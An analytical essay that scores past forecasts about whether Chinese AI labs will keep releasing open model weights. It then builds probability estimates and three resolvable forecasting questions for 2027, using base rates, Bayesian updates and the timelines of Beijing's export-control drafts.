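The most common forecast about the state is that Beijing will stop the release of open models once they become dangerous enough. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: A Tragedy Foretold?* argued soon after R1 that Beijing, which doesn't let civilians buy guns, was unlikely to let anyone download a model that could help one person cut off a city's power. No open model is known to have reached that point, so the forecast hasn't been tested.

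The same article made a forecast that is easier to check. In early 2025, when DeepSeek had no outside funders, ChinaTalk expected ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei to "come knocking" with far more computing power. It worried that such partners could divide DeepSeek, as money and partnerships had divided OpenAI. The forecast was partly right. Huawei sent engineers to help with training and DeepSeek took outside money, but DeepSeek has kept publishing its models.

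In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues expected no imminent change in policy, and they were right for ten months. They also warned that there was "no guarantee" the government's support would continue. This warning is sensible advice for anyone who depends on these models, but no outcome could contradict it.

In July 2026, Shen (2026) reported in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* that analysts expected a regulatory response soon. One of them, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, said that as open models approached the level of cyber and biological risk posed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release.

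The general warning about regulation scores well because MOFCOM published its draft controls on large models 100 days after the article. The word "may" makes Witzke's more specific statement too vague to score, though Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos on one exploit-writing test, is evidence against it. The statement could still be defended, because one hacking test covers far less than the full range of risks that worried Witzke, and the October draft did restrict some AI hacking tools.

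Neither forecast would have helped a user predict the next release. The regulatory response came in a draft that gave open-source models an automatic licence. The draft counts as a success for the prediction that Beijing will regulate open models, but not for the prediction that it will stop them.

### Forecasts that openness would last

Optimists had the better record, but they often made claims that were hard to get wrong. Three days after R1 came out, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Open-Source AI and the Future* (2025) said that open frontier AI would be relevant "for at least the foreseeable future". Events so far support this, but neither "relevant" nor "foreseeable" has a clear limit. A year later, Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* described an open ecosystem taking shape in China and called the collaborative approach "mutually beneficial".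 It made no checkable prediction, and Hugging Face has an interest in that view because it hosts the downloads.

*2025 Open Models Year in Review* (Brand and Lambert, 2025) was more useful. It predicted that in 2026 existing trends would continue, open models would stay within a few months of closed ones, and some open models would pass two trillion parameters. These forecasts were right, though the second was vague. K3 confirmed the third. CAISI's estimates of the gap, 8 months in May and 4 in August, fit the second, but when Brand and Lambert reviewed their predictions in the July podcast, Brand joked that they were safe because they had never said whether "a few" meant three, six or nine.

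The pair also made new predictions for the end of 2026. They expected no open model much larger than three trillion parameters, and a release of five or ten trillion would have surprised them. K3 and K3.1 Pro, at 2.8 trillion, are still the largest open models. The pair also expected a MiniMax model of at least a trillion parameters. M4 is large enough, but MiniMax hasn't yet released its weights.

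A developer has more to lose by publishing a model that leads the field, so forecasts about the gap between open and closed models are relevant here. Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least*, which settles in 2030, is about a claim connected with AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, that open models would stay at least a year behind. Traders gave it a 75% chance. One of them objected that the gap had been under a year since 2023, estimating that Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had each trailed comparable OpenAI models by about eight months, and R1 by about four and a half. CAISI's later figures support the objection. The claim has been wrong so far, but it could still prove right if the gap widens by 2030.

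In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, erred in the other direction by forecasting that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. The forecast extended the trend in how long the best open model had taken to match each level that closed models reached. In November, K3.1 Pro was the top open model on Agent Arena but ranked 13th overall. The last few months of a gap may be the hardest to close, because a developer can copy known methods only until it catches up, and then has to find new ones.

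### What executives said they would do

Executives know more than outside analysts about their own plans, and they can make their forecasts come true. They have changed their minds in favor of opening their models more often than in favor of closing them. Robin Li of Baidu called open source "a kind of IQ tax" on people who didn't work out what it would cost them, but Baidu later opened Ernie 4.5. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot had thought it irrational to open a leading model before he did so with K3.

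Liang Wenfeng's promise that DeepSeek would not turn closed has held for all eight flagships. Because the promise has no end date, it can only be scored as broken or unbroken so far. Liang's reasons have shifted. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China* compared two of his interviews and found that the second focused less on the ideal of sharing and more on proving that Chinese teams could do "hardcore innovation". A closed model could prove that too, but less convincingly, because outsiders couldn't inspect its weights. DeepSeek has also become more commercial since R1, when it had no plan for short-term profit. It kept releasing its weights through both changes, which makes the promise more credible than if nothing had changed.

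Alibaba made a looser promise in March 2026, when Eddie Wu said the company would keep its open-source strategy. It has since continued to publish smaller models and has released the weights of one of the four Max models it has launched. Wu's statement was partly right, though how right depends on what he thought the strategy was.

### The verdicts

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
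| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek will not turn closed | Open, kept so far |
| Jan 2025 | Foundation for American Innovation | Open frontier AI will stay relevant | Too vague |
| Early 2025 | ChinaTalk | Beijing won't accept open models that work as weapons | Open |
| Early 2025 | ChinaTalk | Large companies will offer DeepSeek computing power | Partly right |
| Mar 2025 | Dean Ball | DeepSeek will open its frontier models for 12 months at most | Wrong |
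| 2025 | Claim linked to AI 2027 | Open models will stay at least a year behind | Open, wrong so far |
| Nov 2025 | Nathan Lambert | Z.ai, Meituan or Ant Ling may join the leaders | Right |
| Dec 2025 | Meinhardt and colleagues | No imminent change in Chinese policy | Right |
| Dec 2025 | Brand and Lambert | Open models will stay a few months behind and pass 2 trillion parameters | Right |
| Mar 2026 | Eddie Wu | Alibaba will keep its open-source strategy | Partly right |
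| Apr 2026 | ChinaTalk | Chinese companies are going closed | Wrong |
| Apr 2026 | Nathan Lambert | Ever fewer companies will open near-frontier models | Open, wrong so far |
| Apr 2026 | Nathan Lambert | Chinese open developers will struggle for funds, perhaps from late 2026 | Open |
| July 2026 | Mark Witzke | China may find frontier open models too dangerous | Too vague |
| July 2026 | Nathan Lambert | Chinese companies may be leaning further into openness | Partly right |
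| July 2026 | Lambert and Brand | No open model far above 3 trillion parameters in 2026 | Open until 31 December, right so far |
| Undated | Dborin | A frontier open model on 3 December 2026 | Wrong |

### What the errors have in common

Ball's one-year deadline was too short for either a company decision or a government order to end open-weight releases. DeepSeek launched only three flagship models in that year, so it had few occasions to change its policy. The government also moves slowly. Officials spent months preparing the draft export catalogue and had apparently still not adopted it by early December. Forecasters who expect Beijing to act within a few months of some alarming event need to explain why it would move faster. Their forecasts still need a deadline, because without one they can never be shown to be wrong.

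Analysts also erred by generalizing from one or two companies to all of China. DeepSeek was an unusual example, with only about 150 engineers at the start of 2025, according to ChinaTalk. In April 2026, ChinaTalk based its conclusion about "China's AI companies" mainly on Alibaba and Z.ai. Yet the five open models that led OpenRouter's ranking in July came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios. When one developer closes a model, users who want weights can switch to the other developers, which presumably makes openness more rewarding for them.

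Observers also mistook a decision to keep one model closed for a general policy. Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo private but went on publishing its flagships. Interconnects made the reverse mistake in July when it took Alibaba's decision to open Qwen3.8-Max as a sign of where the industry was heading. A single release is weak evidence of a company's policy when the company publishes some models and sells others.

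The pessimists were also too quick to conclude that rising training costs and officials' worries about powerful open models would lead developers to withhold weights. Both pressures were real, but a company short of money can instead raise prices, change its licence or find investors, and a worried government can require registration or ask developers to remove dangerous material from the training data. Several of these things happened in 2026. Forecasters who predict withholding should explain why these less drastic responses would fail.

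### Forecasts that nobody remembers

This list is unfair to analysts as a group because dramatic forecasts are easier to find. Ball's forecast attracted a betting market, and ChinaTalk's was a headline. Analysts who expected Chinese companies to carry on as before had little reason to write an article saying so.

The distortion could be large. Suppose 100 analysts consider whether DeepSeek will stop releasing its best weights within a year, and 90 expect it to continue. Nine of those 90 publish their forecasts, as do eight of the ten who expect it to stop. If DeepSeek continues, eight of the 17 published forecasts are wrong, or 47%, though only 10% of the analysts were. The verdicts above can therefore show which kinds of reasoning led to mistakes, but not that analysts are usually wrong about China.

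Some less prominent forecasts were accurate. A commenter on ChinaTalk's April article called the closures "the first blip in a long, slow transition" to a mixture of open and closed models, and expected this to take years, with openness still the cultural default. No other forecast described 2026 as well, but the comment drew far less attention than the article's headline.

Writers can reduce the problem by revisiting all their predictions, as Brand and Lambert did. Similarly, *fast-following the Moonshot* (2025) quoted a year-old prediction that DeepSeek would probably be "a blip on the radar of history" and then explained what had changed since.

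Even so, the quiet forecasts shouldn't get too much credit. The simplest method is to assume that each developer will do the same with its next flagship's weights as it did with its last. For DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, that rule would have been right 17 times out of 19, counting Qwen3.7-Max and treating Qwen4-Max as closed. It would have missed only Alibaba's changes of course with Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max, and none of the forecasts in the table predicted those either.

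## Making a forecast for 2027

The rule that each developer will repeat its last decision gives only a yes or a no, but a forecast needs a probability. One way to estimate it is to start from the developer's record, adjust for any warning signs, and then allow for possible government intervention. Because some of the inputs are guesses, forecasters should state them so that readers can substitute their own.

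### Base rates by developer

Laplace's rule, which gave a 1 in 10 chance that DeepSeek's next flagship will be closed, works for any developer. With *n* flagships launched and *w* of them withheld, the chance of withholding the next one is:

(*w* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that before the first launch, every withholding rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. If the true rate is θ, the chance of *n* open releases in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Averaging θ over all possible rates, with more weight on those that fit the record better, gives:

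∫θ(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ ÷ ∫(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The table applies the rule to the flagships launched since January 2025 and treats Qwen4-Max as withheld.

| Developer | Flagships | Withheld | Chance of withholding the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 8 | 0 | 10% |
| Moonshot | 6 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Z.ai | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 4 | 3 | 67% |
| MiniMax | 1 | 0 | 33% |
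| ByteDance | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The last two figures are poor estimates. MiniMax's 33% is probably too high because the count leaves out several models the company has published. The rule assigns ByteDance the default 50% because the count includes no dated flagship from the company, though ByteDance has shown no sign of publishing one.

The rule also treats each launch as a separate decision, which often isn't true. DeepSeek's eight flagships fall into four pairs of closely related models, such as the V4 Pro preview and its official version. If DeepSeek made only four decisions, the rule gives 1 in 6, or 17%, instead of 10%.

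The count also depends on the starting date. For Moonshot, it begins with K2 and leaves out the earlier closed Kimi models. Starting there is reasonable if K2 marked a lasting change of policy, but it makes the company look more consistent than it has been.

A change in the rules can make the whole record less relevant. For example, once Baidu announced that it would open its next Ernie models, the announcement was a better guide than its record of keeping models closed. All eight of DeepSeek's flagships came out before it published its new release policy on 3 December 2026, so we can't use them to judge how the company will apply it.

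### From the next flagship to a whole year

A question about 2027 covers every flagship a developer launches that year. For a developer that has published all *n* of its flagships, Laplace's rule gives this chance of withholding at least one of the next *k*:

*k* ÷ (*n* + *k* + 1)

DeepSeek launched four flagships in 2025 and four in 2026. If it launches four more in 2027, the chance that it withholds the weights of at least one is 4 ÷ 13, or 31%. Treating each launch as an independent 10% risk gives 34%, which is slightly higher because it ignores what we would learn about the company from each open release.

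If we count years instead of models, the rule gives 1 ÷ (2 + 2), or 25%, because DeepSeek has gone nearly two years without withholding a flagship model. Counting years may be better if DeepSeek sets a policy and applies it to every model.

Both figures cover withholding for any reason, including a government order. They are also somewhat too high, because DeepSeek had already published V2 and V3 before R1 and promised to continue. A forecaster might therefore put the chance that DeepSeek itself decides to withhold a flagship in 2027 at 15%, and estimate the chance of a government order separately. The 15% is a judgement, but given the calculations, a forecast of 2% or 60% would need a special explanation.

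### Updating on a warning sign

Suppose DeepSeek then launches a flagship model without releasing its weights the same day. A 15% chance of withholding means odds of 15 to 85. If this sign is twice as likely before withholding as before an open release, Bayes' rule doubles the odds to 30 to 85, or a probability of 30 ÷ 115 (26%).

Past false alarms limit how large that ratio can be. Even if every withheld flagship followed the sign, the ratio couldn't exceed 1 divided by the share of open flagships that followed it. Not counting their first models, Moonshot and Z.ai have published eight flagships. Two of them, K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, came after a flagship whose weights were released late. That share is 25%, so the ratio for these companies is at most about 4, which would raise a 15% chance to 41%.

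The record provides no lower limit for the ratio, because neither company has withheld a flagship. The true ratio could be 1, which would make the sign useless. The upper limit is also rough, because it rests on only eight cases.

Late weights from DeepSeek could be a stronger warning sign. None of its seven flagships since R1 is known to have followed a flagship whose weights came late, so Laplace's rule puts the false-alarm rate at 1 in 9. The likelihood ratio could therefore be as high as 9, which would raise the forecast from 15% to as much as 61%.

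The estimate should fall when a warning sign doesn't appear. A forecaster who raises it after every delay but never lowers it after an on-time release will drift towards predicting a stop. Suppose late weights come before half of withheld flagships and a quarter of open ones, which again makes the ratio 2. If the weights arrive on time, the ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.75, which lowers a 15% estimate to 10.5%.

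Forecasters also shouldn't count two signs separately if they have the same cause. Kimi K3 had both late weights and a restrictive licence, probably because Moonshot wanted to earn more from hosting. Doubling the odds for each sign would raise the probability from 15% to 41%, but the second sign added little once the first was known, and Moonshot published its next flagship.

### Adding the government's part

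Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the government stops DeepSeek from publishing a flagship in 2027. If the two routes are independent, DeepSeek publishes everything only if neither happens:

1 − (0.85 × 0.90) = 23.5%

This is close to the 25% that came from counting years, which is mildly reassuring, since that method didn't separate the causes.

The routes may not be independent. A model with strong hacking skills could both fail DeepSeek's own safety review and worry officials, so the two causes would tend to occur together and the total would be lower than 23.5%. The total would be 15% if the state route happened only when DeepSeek would have withheld the model anyway, and 25% if the two never happened together. They might not happen together because officials have nothing to refuse once a company has decided to keep its weights private.

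So the assumption about independence can change the answer by at most 10 percentage points, and in most realistic cases by much less. The 10% itself deserves more attention. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, but suggests the agreement on open weights might be less durable than those leaders believed. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article written a week after the draft export controls came out, argued that Beijing wasn't cutting off the supply of models but was making clear that it could. Both accounts are consistent with a risk well below 50% but above zero.

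### One developer or all of them

Widening a question from one named developer to any of several raises the probability, as the example of nine developers showed. Requiring all of them to withhold lowers it sharply. Using the base rates for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, and assuming that they decide independently:

- the chance that DeepSeek withholds is 10%
- the chance that at least one of the four withholds is 1 − (0.90 × 0.875 × 0.833 × 0.333), or 78%
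- the chance that all four withhold is 0.10 × 0.125 × 0.167 × 0.667, or about 0.14%

Alibaba accounts for most of the 78%. Without it, the chance that at least one of the other three withholds is 34%.

The possibility of a government order changes the last figure far more than the others. A 5% chance of an order binding all four companies raises the chance that all of them withhold from 0.14% to about 5.1%, but raises the chance that at least one does only from 78% to 79%. Forecasters should therefore focus on a company's business when predicting what it will do, and on Beijing's policy when predicting what the whole industry will do. Because developers influence one another, the chance that all four withhold without an order is probably higher than 0.14%.

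### What is due in 2027

| Date | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Qwen4-Max has been on sale for 90 days | It counts as withheld if Alibaba hasn't published the weights |
| First quarter | Possible Hong Kong listing of Moonshot | New investors, and more information about revenue |
| 3 March | MiniMax M4 has been on sale for 90 days | Tests MiniMax's promise to publish after safety checks |
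| 28 April to 7 October | Adoption of the export catalogue, if it takes as long as the last two revisions | Replaces registration with licences |
| No date | DeepSeek V4.1 Pro | Probably the first large model under DeepSeek's new release policy |

The dates for the catalogue are based on how long two earlier revisions took from draft to adoption. The first took 356 days, from a draft dated 30 December 2022 (Mayer Brown, *China Proposed Changes to the “Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted”*, 2023) to MOFCOM's adoption of the final version on 21 December 2023 (Covington, *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2023). The next took 194 days, from the opening of comments on 2 January 2025 (HSF Kramer, *China’s MOFCOM proposes to restrict batteries related technologies*) to adoption on 15 July 2025 (HSF Kramer, 2025). Adding those two intervals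 to 16 October 2026 gives the range in the table, but two cases are too few to rule out an earlier or later date.

The final text may also differ from the draft. The 2023 version dropped the draft's controls on some solar technologies, including large wafers, according to Hogan Lovells. In 2025 MOFCOM kept the controls on battery materials but changed the technical limits, according to Project Blue's *China restricts export of battery cathode material and lithium extraction technologies* (2025). The limit of 2 trillion parameters and the automatic licence for open-source releases could therefore both change.

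Both earlier revisions took effect on the day MOFCOM published them. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai now often publish a model's weights 11 to 14 days after launching it, so one of them could launch a model under the old rules and have to publish its weights under the new ones. Lawyers told Yuyuan Tantian that companies also want clearer operating guidance. Such guidance could matter as much as the catalogue if it explains what an automatic licence requires.

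A stock market listing could make Moonshot more or less likely to release its best weights. Shareholders may want a product that only Moonshot can sell, but Z.ai has released the weights of every flagship model since it listed in January 2026, though it kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. A prospectus might show whether Moonshot earns much from companies that host K3.

DeepSeek has no known plan to go public. Peng reported in October that Tencent was backing DeepSeek's funding round, and that some sources put the total as high as $15 billion.

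### Common rules for three questions

For each of the three questions below, YES means less openness. Dates are in Beijing time. Withholding has the same meaning as in the count of past releases. A developer has 90 days from launch to publish the weights, which must be downloadable both inside and outside China. A release counts even if its licence is restrictive or some features are missing, but a leak or the release of a smaller or older model does not.

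An open preview counts as a launch, but an invitation-only test doesn't. The deadline for a model launched on 31 December 2027 is 30 March 2028, so all three questions close on 31 March 2028.

The probability ranges are the author's illustrations, not market prices or published forecasts.

### Question 1: will DeepSeek withhold a flagship?

Will DeepSeek launch a flagship in 2027 and fail to publish its weights within 90 days?

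- The flagship is the general-purpose language model that DeepSeek describes as its most capable. If DeepSeek doesn't say, it is the company's highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 30 days after launch.
- An update counts if DeepSeek lists it as a new version in its change log and it is the company's flagship at the time.
- The question settles YES as soon as one flagship passes 90 days without published weights.
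- It settles NO at closing if DeepSeek launched at least one flagship and published all of them in time.
- If DeepSeek launches no flagship in 2027, the question is void.

The illustrative range is 15% to 28%. The low end combines a 10% chance that DeepSeek decides to withhold a model with a 5% chance that the government stops it. The high end uses 20% and 10%.

How DeepSeek releases V4.1 Pro would change this estimate most. If DeepSeek sold access to the model for several weeks without giving a release date for the weights, the probability should probably rise above 50%. If it released the weights on launch day, the estimate should fall towards the bottom of the range, because that would show that its new policy allows it to release a large model's weights.

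### Question 2: will the best Chinese model be hosted-only?

Will the highest-ranked Chinese model at the end of 2027 be one whose weights its developer withholds?

- The ranking is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at noon on 31 December 2027. If the index has closed, Agent Arena replaces it.
- A model is Chinese if its developer has its headquarters in mainland China on that date.
- The question settles YES if the top Chinese model passes 90 days after launch without published weights, and NO if the developer publishes them in time.
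- If several models tie for first place, one with published weights is enough for NO.

The tie rule could decide the question, since K3 and GLM-5.3 had the same score in August 2026.

The answer can be estimated by multiplying each developer's chance of leading by its chance of withholding the model, then adding the results. In this table, the chances of leading are guesses, and the chances of withholding come from Laplace's rule.

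| Possible leader | Chance of leading | Chance of withholding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 30% | 67% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Moonshot | 20% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Z.ai | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Anyone else | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 34% |

"Anyone else" includes ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and newcomers. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compared three companies now building their own models to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. Nobody knows what such companies would do with a model that led the field.

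Lowering Alibaba's chance of leading to 15%, and scaling the other developers' chances in proportion, gives a forecast of 27%. Raising it to 45% gives 41%. Adding a 5% chance of a government order covering all developers brings that to 44%. The illustrative range is 27% to 44%, which is higher than the range for DeepSeek mainly because Alibaba could lead.

Independent test results in late 2027 would move the estimate most. The chance of a YES would be about 67% if Alibaba were certain to lead and about 10% if DeepSeek were. Whether Alibaba publishes the Qwen4-Max weights matters less. If it did so by 14 February, the chance that it withholds the next Max model would fall from 67% to 50%, which would lower the overall estimate by only 5 percentage points.

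### Question 3: will the government refuse an export registration?

Will the Chinese government refuse permission to publish a flagship's weights in 2027, in a way that becomes public?

- The question covers any Chinese developer's attempt to register or license the release of a flagship language model's weights.
- It settles YES if MOFCOM or another authority rejects the registration or licence, or orders the developer not to publish after it has applied, at any time in 2027.
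- The evidence must be a stock exchange filing, a statement from the developer or the government, or separate reports by two news organisations that each have their own sources.
- A slow decision doesn't count. Nor does a request for changes, if the developer makes them and then publishes.
- The question settles NO if no such evidence appears by closing.

A forecast for 2027 has to cover both registrations and licences because the revised catalogue will replace the registration duty under Announcement No. 48 with licensing. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that unlisted technology can be exported freely with only a contract registration, so officials would have no licence to refuse for a model below the catalogue's limits.

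Some refusals would be hard to detect. CSET notes that the catalogue doesn't describe how officials review exports of restricted technology, which other laws cover. In the statement carried by Phoenix News, MOFCOM told exporters to judge for themselves whether the registration duty covers their technology, so some developers may never file anything. Press reports of a "refusal" should also be read carefully, since *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) called the first registrations an "approval".

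Multiplying a 3% to 10% chance of a formal refusal by a 30% to 50% chance that the refusal becomes public gives an illustrative range of about 1% to 5%. This is lower than the part of the DeepSeek estimate attributed to government action, even though it covers every developer, because officials who wanted to stop a release would probably tell the company before it applied. A NO would therefore be only weak evidence that the government had not intervened.

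The final catalogue would change this estimate most. If it limited the automatic licence to models below a certain size or ability, officials would have to decide whether to license each flagship model, and refusals would become a normal part of the process.
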